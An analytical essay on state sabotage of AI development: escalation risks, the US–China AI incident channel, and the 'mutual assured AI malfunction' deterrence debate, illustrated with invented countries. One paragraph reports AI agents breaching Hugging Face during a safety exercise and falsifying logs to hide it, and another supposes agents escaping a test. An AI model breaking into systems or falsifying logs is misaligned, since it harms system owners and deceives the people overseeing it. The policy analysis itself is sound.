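The war game is much weaker evidence about escalation. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that players had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. But the published account mostly concerns how well each side protected or disrupted its targets, and CSIS itself recommends that future games vary the risk of escalation. The agent also learned from China's past operations, so it may not show what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis unlike any they have faced.

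### Whether sabotage of AI is different

Leaders may believe that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will stay ahead permanently, which would make them more willing to escalate. Suppose Arvania retaliates by spoiling Belmark's training run, and Belmark is deciding whether to bomb Tarn's data centre. Belmark thinks that bombing has a 30% chance of restoring its position, but that it would lose 15 in the further conflict. If Belmark would lose 10 by falling behind, bombing gains it 3 on average, which is less than 15, so it holds back. If falling behind would be permanent and the loss would be 100, bombing gains it 30 on average, so it escalates. With these figures, Belmark gains from escalating whenever the loss from falling behind is more than 50.

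Borghard and Lonergan think the risk of escalation is greatest when the stakes are high and one side wants to escalate but has no cyber operation that would do enough damage. That side may then turn to physical force. They think this would be rare because a single cyber incident is unlikely to do enough harm to provoke it. But a government that believed it was about to lose the AI race might consider one incident harmful enough.

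Some people in Washington believe in a permanent lead. None of the studies above tested whether that belief would make them escalate, so any answer is conjecture. Iran considered its nuclear programme vital and still didn't answer Stuxnet with military force, which is some evidence against escalation. But Iran was much weaker than the United States, and it could replace its centrifuges and carry on.

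A state could also mistake sabotage of a shared data centre for preparation for a military attack. Suppose Belmark's army analyses satellite images for signs of a missile launch at the same site where Belmark's AI developer trains its models. If Arvania cuts the cooling to stop a training run, the army's analysis stops too, and Belmark's officers might conclude that Arvania was blinding them before an attack. There appears to be no public case of damage to a shared AI data centre leading to this kind of escalation.

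AI agents could act before officials have time to consult each other, and there is now evidence that agents can attack without orders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face breach during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident seems to have started a conflict between governments, perhaps partly because the victims were in the United States and a country friendly to it.

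A spiral between two states' automated defences is still conjecture, but it could develop quickly. If each side weighs its own losses 20% more heavily than the other side does, a reply that one side considers equal will look 20% too harsh to the other, and each reply will be 20% larger than the last. After twelve replies, the damage would be almost nine times what it was at the start. That would take a year if each reply took a month to prepare, leaving people most of the year to notice and stop the spiral, but only a day if AI agents prepared each reply in two hours.

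Governments could prevent this by requiring a person to approve every reply, but the nuclear game suggests they might not. Several vulnerable teams wanted to automate nuclear launches or let junior commanders order them, so that a cyberattack couldn't stop them from retaliating. If people will do this with nuclear weapons, even in a game, they may also do it with cyber defences.

Governments may also discover the damage long after the event, as happened with Stuxnet and fast16. The delay might help, because anger fades and investigators have more time. But suppose Belmark tampered with Tarn's data last year, has since stopped, and is now negotiating a treaty with Arvania. If Tarn finds the tampering this week, Arvania may see it as evidence of bad faith, and Belmark may see any retaliation as unprovoked. The discovery could also come during a crisis over something else. Any prediction of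 how leaders would react is guesswork, because the published incident data mostly cover attacks that somebody noticed.

### Keeping a reply limited

A proportionate reply gives Belmark less reason to escalate, and the incident data suggest that exchanges of similar size usually stay small. But each side may count its own losses more heavily than the other's. In the example of the twelve replies, where each side overestimates its losses by 20%, the exchange would shrink if each did only 80% of the damage it thought it had suffered, because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96. If Arvania alone held back, it would have to stay below about 70%. Holding back in either way weakens deterrence.

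Arvania could reduce misunderstandings by privately telling Belmark what the retaliation is for, what it will not target, and that no more will follow. Before acting, Arvania could also warn Belmark to remove its operatives. In the Tantalus wargame, described in War on the Rocks, threats deterred cyber operations as often as they deterred physical attacks, but players made them far less often when they expected a cyber operation. Governments may be underusing such threats, although players risk less than real leaders when they make one.

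Delay also helps, because it gives Arvania time to check its evidence and Belmark time to explain itself. The damage at Tarn is already done, so Arvania loses little by waiting a few weeks before it imposes sanctions. It shouldn't wait to remove intruders who are still tampering with the data. A government that fears looking weak could announce at once that it is investigating and will respond.

Warnings and explanations have to reach someone who can act on them. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center link, which was set up for nuclear matters, to communicate about cyber incidents. The United States and China have been trying to build something similar for AI.

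### The US–China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. In November 2024, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

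The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026. Then Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusually powerful hacking abilities, which alarmed both governments.

On 25 September 2026, during President Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had given no starting date and hadn't said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

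Progress since then has been modest. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development on 12 November. The two governments had promised another round of talks by the end of November, but it isn't clear from press coverage whether the talks took place.

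Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's standard, the tampering at Tarn might qualify because of its cost, but a quiet intrusion that had not yet done damage probably would not.

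A channel would help most if nobody had intended the attack. If AI agents from a Belmark company escaped from a test and broke into Tarn, Belmark could warn Arvania before Arvania's analysts started looking for a motive. But Belmark could give the same explanation after deliberate sabotage. To be convincing, it would have to share logs that Arvania could check, and those might reveal how its models work. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such sensitive information.

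He also points out that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Arvania can't warn Belmark about an escaped agent if the developer doesn't report it, and it can't ask Belmark about tampering that Tarn has decided to call a software bug.

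## Preventive sabotage as a deterrent: mutual assured AI malfunction

In most of the examples so far, Belmark is the attacker and Arvania is trying to deter it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Belmark would threaten sabotage if Arvania tried to dominate its rivals through AI. If the threat worked, Arvania would hold back and Belmark would never have to damage anything.

### The proposal

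Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) was proposed in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a country that had it alone could overpower all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none has much reason to pursue superintelligence alone.

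Belmark could escalate in steps. It would start by spying on Tarn to find out what the company was building, then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack, for example to disable a data centre's power or cooling. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, and the last would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures would give Arvania several chances to back down and let Belmark find out whether those measures were enough.

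Escalating through these steps could easily start a war by mistake, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make it safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they would find threatening and how they would respond. They would build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals check what the data centres were doing, so that nobody destroyed one that only ran public chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections.

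MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, which has confused some of the debate. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its three proposers say they expect it to become the default. If they are right, Belmark may sabotage Tarn whether or not anyone has endorsed MAIM. MAIM also recommends that governments accept this and keep their own AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. It is much harder to persuade the leading country of the recommendation than of the prediction.

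### The premises

The argument needs five things to be true:

1. A rival that had superintelligence alone would threaten a state's survival.
2. The state can see the rival's bid in time to act.
3. It can disable the project.
4. Its threat to do so is credible and tied to a clear red line.
5. The rival would rather hold back than suffer sabotage and strike back.

Critics have attacked every one of them. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and his centre funds it, and it had also published one of the main critiques.

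In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds of a shorter version of the argument, in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but even a more optimistic 80% for each step would give only 51%.

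### A threat to survival

If Tarn built a superintelligence and Belmark had nothing similar, Arvania might use it to develop weapons that Belmark couldn't counter, perhaps ones that could disable Belmark's nuclear forces. Arvania could promise not to use them, but Belmark would have no way to enforce the promise. Tarn might also lose control of its model, which would endanger Belmark even if Arvania's intentions were peaceful.

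The gap between the two countries matters more here than how capable Tarn's model is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap would be large. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft might even replace sabotage, since it narrows the gap without stopping anyone's work. They also expect that nuclear powers could protect their weapons well enough to retaliate, even against a country with superintelligence.

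Mazarr, a RAND strategist, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant scientific idea takes time to test and manufacture, so he doubts there would be a single moment when one country gained control over the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do all the research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the old pace. They point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for something like this, and argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

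Nobody knows who is right about the speed, but Belmark will act on what its leaders believe. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 suggests that this could change quickly.

### Seeing the bid in time

Belmark can count Tarn's chips and data centres from outside, but these are a poor guide to how close Tarn is to a breakthrough. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent far less on R1 than American developers spent on comparable models, partly because of better algorithms, so a spy who only counted chips would have missed it. Senior American officials said the model had surprised them.

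Arnold describes other difficulties. Research may be spread over many companies and sites. Governments may put out false information to make their progress look slower. The spying that MAIM relies on also helps a state copy its rival's work, so if Arvania caught Belmark's agents inside Tarn, it couldn't tell whether they were checking for danger or trying to catch up.

Belmark can miss a real bid for dominance, or it can attack a harmless project. The more it fears the first mistake, the more often it will make the second. Suppose Belmark would lose 100 if Arvania became dominant, and expects to lose 20 to retaliation if it sabotages Tarn's project. If sabotage is sure to work, Belmark should attack as soon as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project is a real bid. At that threshold, four attacks out of five would hit a harmless project. If Belmark feared a loss of 1,000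 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 2%.

Arvania can also work this out, and might attack Belmark before Belmark attacks Tarn. Arnold warns that each side could persuade itself to attack first only because it expected the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the transparency they propose would help. They have a point, since Belmark would fear Tarn's project even if nobody had written about MAIM. But under their proposal, governments would also prepare attacks and announce when they would use them, which makes a misreading more likely to end in an attack.

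The transparency may also be hard to get. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for an institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, finds the proposal circular. Belmark is supposed to win the right to inspect Tarn by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it doesn't know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks that Belmark would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, and that states have good reason to resist this kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with ordinary spying and move on to inspections later, which works only if the spying is good enough from the start.

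Analysts also disagree about the speed of AI progress. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes days, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the step from automated research to superintelligence taking months to years. Delaney notes that very fast progress could take China by surprise, but very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM is therefore most relevant if progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves it time to react.

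### Stopping the project or delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could already disable a frontier project. The data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

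MIRI accepts that sabotage can do damage but doubts that it can do more than delay AI development, since developers can return to an earlier snapshot. Even Stuxnet, designed for one particular plant, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. Abecassis also mentions tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other in secret, yet both sides kept going, only more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

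A missile attack would work only if it hit enough targets. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, questioned whether the threat was credible. In Mazarr's later summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Belmark might not need to hit hundreds if Tarn depended on two or three huge sites. But Tarn could move to other companies' data centres, much as Yandex restored most of its services within weeks of Ukraine's strikes.

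Delaney lists more extreme measures, including the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. He also suggests a much cheaper measure, in which China claims to have planted hidden flaws in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the American armed forces might hesitate to use the model until someone could show that it had no such flaws.

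Whether the threat of a delay is enough to deter Arvania depends on what it would gain by holding back. Rehman and colleagues object that a country that stops its own project loses much the same thing as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to Arvania. If sabotage ends the project, Arvania loses the 20 it invested. If sabotage only delays it, Arvania still gains 40. The table shows how likely successful sabotage would have to be before Arvania preferred to hold back.

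| Value to Arvania of holding back | If sabotage ends the project | If sabotage only delays it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 83% | Even certainty is too little |
| 30 | Above 58% | Even certainty is too little |
| 50 | Above 42% | Above 83% |

In the top row, Belmark would have to be nearly perfect at noticing the bid, deciding to act and succeeding. If the three are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 94%. The threat becomes much more useful if the other country gains something by holding back, for example because Belmark agrees to slow down too and both countries share the benefits of safer AI.

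Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is worthwhile even against a country that refuses to stop. They argue that the country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it was hostile. That inference is doubtful because the country has good reasons to protect itself from thieves and criminals, whatever its intentions. Its rivals could mistake ordinary caution for a bid for dominance.

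### Where to draw the line

MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern the red line. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The other four are that the state can carry out its threat, is willing to do so, threatens a loss greater than the gain, and faces an opponent that weighs losses against gains. Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem.

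A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent, so a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated research, where a very large number of AI systems design the next generation without people. But automation can increase gradually. If AI did 30% of Tarn's research in spring, 60% in summer and 90% in winter, Belmark would struggle to say which increase justified an attack. By 100%, it might have very little time left to act.

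Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the risk probably makes Russia more careful.

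Vagueness works better in these cases than it would for AI. A state that attacks a power grid knows it is attacking, whereas Tarn's engineers could unknowingly cross a vague line during normal work. We also can't be sure that the nuclear threat protected the grid, since rivals may not have wanted to disable it.

MIRI would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Spies and satellites could monitor these more easily, and an attack would come long before a rival was close to superintelligence. But enforcing that threshold would also stop or delay a lot of useful AI.

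Belmark must also be willing to carry out its threat. Most governments now regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, since mutual nuclear destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. International law doesn't currently support this, because self-defence requires an armed attack and training a model isn't one.

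Wildeford and Delaney also object that attribution is too difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on it, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage Tarn even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They are right that the threat of damage can work this way, but they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far, and an anonymous attack can't do that reliably. Tarn's engineers spent ten weeks blaming their own code, so they could hardly have taken the tampering as a warning from Belmark.

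### What the target would do

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, meaning that Belmark acts to prevent a danger rather than to answer an attack. But MAIM does rely on any retaliation by Arvania being too mild to make Belmark regret the sabotage.

Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down, because its public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China. But American leaders might see a settlement as weakness, or think that China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

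Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could resist by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its data centres and hiding how far its research had got. The threat could build on the country's 2018 nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

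Such threats might not work, because almost no punishment will stop Belmark from attacking if it fears that Tarn's model will destroy it. That fear helps MAIM, because it makes Belmark's threat to attack believable. But Arvania may be just as afraid of Belmark's AI, in which case it won't readily give up its own.

Belmark could make a settlement easier by restraining its own developers. If Belmark sabotaged Tarn while its own developers raced ahead, Arvania would reasonably conclude that Belmark was trying to win, and would be more likely to escalate. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

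A deal between the two would still leave out other countries. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete by building its own. Hendrycks and Khoja say such a country might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. In a hypothetical case, Arvania and Belmark have both agreed to slow down when Dorland cripples one of Tarn's data centres. If Arvania blames Belmark, the agreement could collapse even though both countries kept it.

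### Why nuclear deterrence was more patient

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Mazarr thinks the proposal gets the logic backwards. The Cold War stayed stable because each side had a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Neither side could gain by striking first, and in a crisis leaders could wait to check whether a warning was real.

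MAIM depends on a first strike. Belmark has to act before Tarn finishes, because a finished superintelligence might be able to block the attack. If Belmark's leaders get an alarming but doubtful report, they could lose their only chance by waiting a month for better information. Arvania has a reason to hurry, since it will be safe from sabotage once it has finished. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

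Hendrycks and Khoja say the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid and that critics take it too seriously. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They hope only that MAIM will hold off a destabilising race for some years, until governments can build something more reliable.

Iran is a discouraging comparison. It didn't give up enrichment after Stuxnet, and the United States bombed it in 2025 and went to war with it in 2026. Sabotage may well have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but it didn't produce a stable understanding between the two governments. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States and China.

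### If good security leaves only missiles

A government that accepts MAIM has to consider that stronger cybersecurity could provoke a physical attack. Belmark has little reason to bomb anything if it can slow Tarn's training by hacking. But if Tarn's defences become too good for Belmark's hackers, a frightened Belmark may decide that missiles are its only remaining option.

Suppose Belmark always tries hacking Tarn's AI project first, and turns to missiles a quarter of the time when hacking fails. If hacking has a 40% chance of success, there is a 15% chance of a missile strike. Better security cuts the chance of successful hacking to 10%, but raises the chance of a missile strike to 22.5%, which puts the people who work in the data centre in more danger. If missiles always work, the overall chance that Tarn loses its project still falls, from 55% to 32.5%.

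For this reason, Delaney says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not aim for level 5, the strictest level on RAND's security scale. Weaker defences would let rivals see what an American project was doing and sabotage it without explosives. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

But Tarn can't leave a gap that only Belmark could use. Dorland or a skilled criminal group could use the same weakness to steal the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which requires good security. A middle level of security might stop criminals and still let major states in, but nobody has shown that a company could hold its defences at that level, especially as AI makes hacking easier. An agreed inspection would let Belmark see inside more safely, but it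 wouldn't give Belmark a way to stop the project.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Critics and defenders of MAIM mostly discuss attacks by a lagging state on the leader. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked more widely at when states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They identified factors that increase or reduce the pressure for war and applied them to three scenarios. They found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI seemed more likely than an attack to prevent one.

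In the invented case, this means Arvania might be more likely to attack Belmark's project after Tarn succeeds than Belmark is to attack Tarn's beforehand, plausibly because Arvania would then be stronger and have less to fear from retaliation. If so, MAIM's safety measures could backfire for Belmark, because building its data centres in remote places and opening them to inspection would also make them easier targets for a dominant Arvania.

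Leaders' beliefs about AI strongly affect the risk of war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, they may make an attack more likely, but keeping leaders ignorant seems irresponsible. MAIM can't avoid this dilemma, because it needs leaders on both sides to believe that superintelligence would be decisive. Delaney lists raising China's concern about American AI among the policies that a supporter of MAIM should favour.

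In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. They count this danger among the reasons not to race, although they think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing.

### Mutual sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the basic version, a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. The equilibrium is therefore for both to sabotage, although both would be better off cooperating, which brings the most economic growth.

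The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from Root. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same numbers for a choice between racing and not racing. Arvania's payoff comes first.

| | Belmark cooperates | Belmark sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Arvania cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Arvania sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Belmark cooperates, Arvania gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If Belmark sabotages, Arvania gets 2 from sabotage and nothing from cooperation. Sabotage is better for Arvania in both cases, and Belmark faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

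Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM's threat of sabotage to make both sides hold back, but in Root's basic game both sides carry out the sabotage. This result looks more like the tabletop exercises in MIRI's essay, where each side damaged the other's work and carried on with its own.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. There are only two players, each acts as a single decision-maker, and in the basic game they choose once. Sabotage must also leave the saboteur better off after accounting for lost trade and the risk of war. Suppose these reduce the saboteur's payoff by 1.5. Arvania then gets only 2.5 from sabotaging a cooperative Belmark, so it prefers to cooperate and get 3. If it expects Belmark to sabotage, it prefers to sabotage too, because 0.5 is better than 0. The outcome now depends on whether they trust each other to cooperate. If the reduction were 2.5, neither would sabotage.

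Repeating the game can also help, because each side can punish sabotage in later rounds. With the payoffs in the table, both sides can keep cooperating if any sabotage ends cooperation for good and they see at least a 50% chance of another round. In Root's model, however, repetition makes the competition worse, as do the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and of "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce. More generally, a country that expects AGI to settle the rivalry for good has little reason to worry about later rounds.

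The last version of Root's model adds dangers to both countries, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, which could make cooperation worthwhile. A separate RAND model focuses on the choice of whether to speed up AGI development, and weighs the benefit of being first against the risks. The results of both models depend on how large those risks are and what Chinese and American leaders believe about them, neither of which the models can establish.

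### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM starts from his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He thinks the main danger would then be a growing number of serious but separate threats, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease. Bombing a rival's data centres would do nothing about most of them. His strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts.

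Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together on dangers they both fear. The United States would also try to learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to panic. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society able to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller recommend similar protection for the industry in their rideout strategy. Mazarr also wants the country to keep many ways to retaliate, so that nobody with a superintelligence could expect to attack it without consequences.

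Such a strategy would remove some of the pressure on Belmark to act early. If Belmark could survive an attack by Arvania and still retaliate, it could risk waiting to see what Tarn's model could do.

Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. Delaney explains that such promises are hard to make binding, because nobody could punish Arvania for breaking its word once it had overwhelming power. Delaney suggests that a developer could build the promise into the AI itself, so that it refused to help overthrow a foreign government and blocked attempts to build a replacement without that limit. Belmark would need some way to check that the AI had this limit, and Arvania might not want to restrict itself.

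Parts of the strategy also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to reassure China and be open about its posture, but he also proposes hiding and dispersing parts of US AI infrastructure to make it more resilient. If Arvania hides Tarn's computers to protect them from sabotage, Belmark may suspect a secret bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily protected race would cause this kind of panic. Investing to keep up can also look like racing.

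As a compromise, Arvania could spread its data centres over many sites but declare them all and let Belmark inspect them. Arvania would lose the protection of secrecy, though an attacker would still have to hit many sites at once.

The strategy is weakest if Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress. He accepts that a single, profound breakthrough could confront one country with the prospect of defeat, and says his approach has "shock absorbers" for such a moment. Belmark would then have to decide whether its backups, Arvania's promises and its remaining power to retaliate made it safe enough not to attack Tarn.
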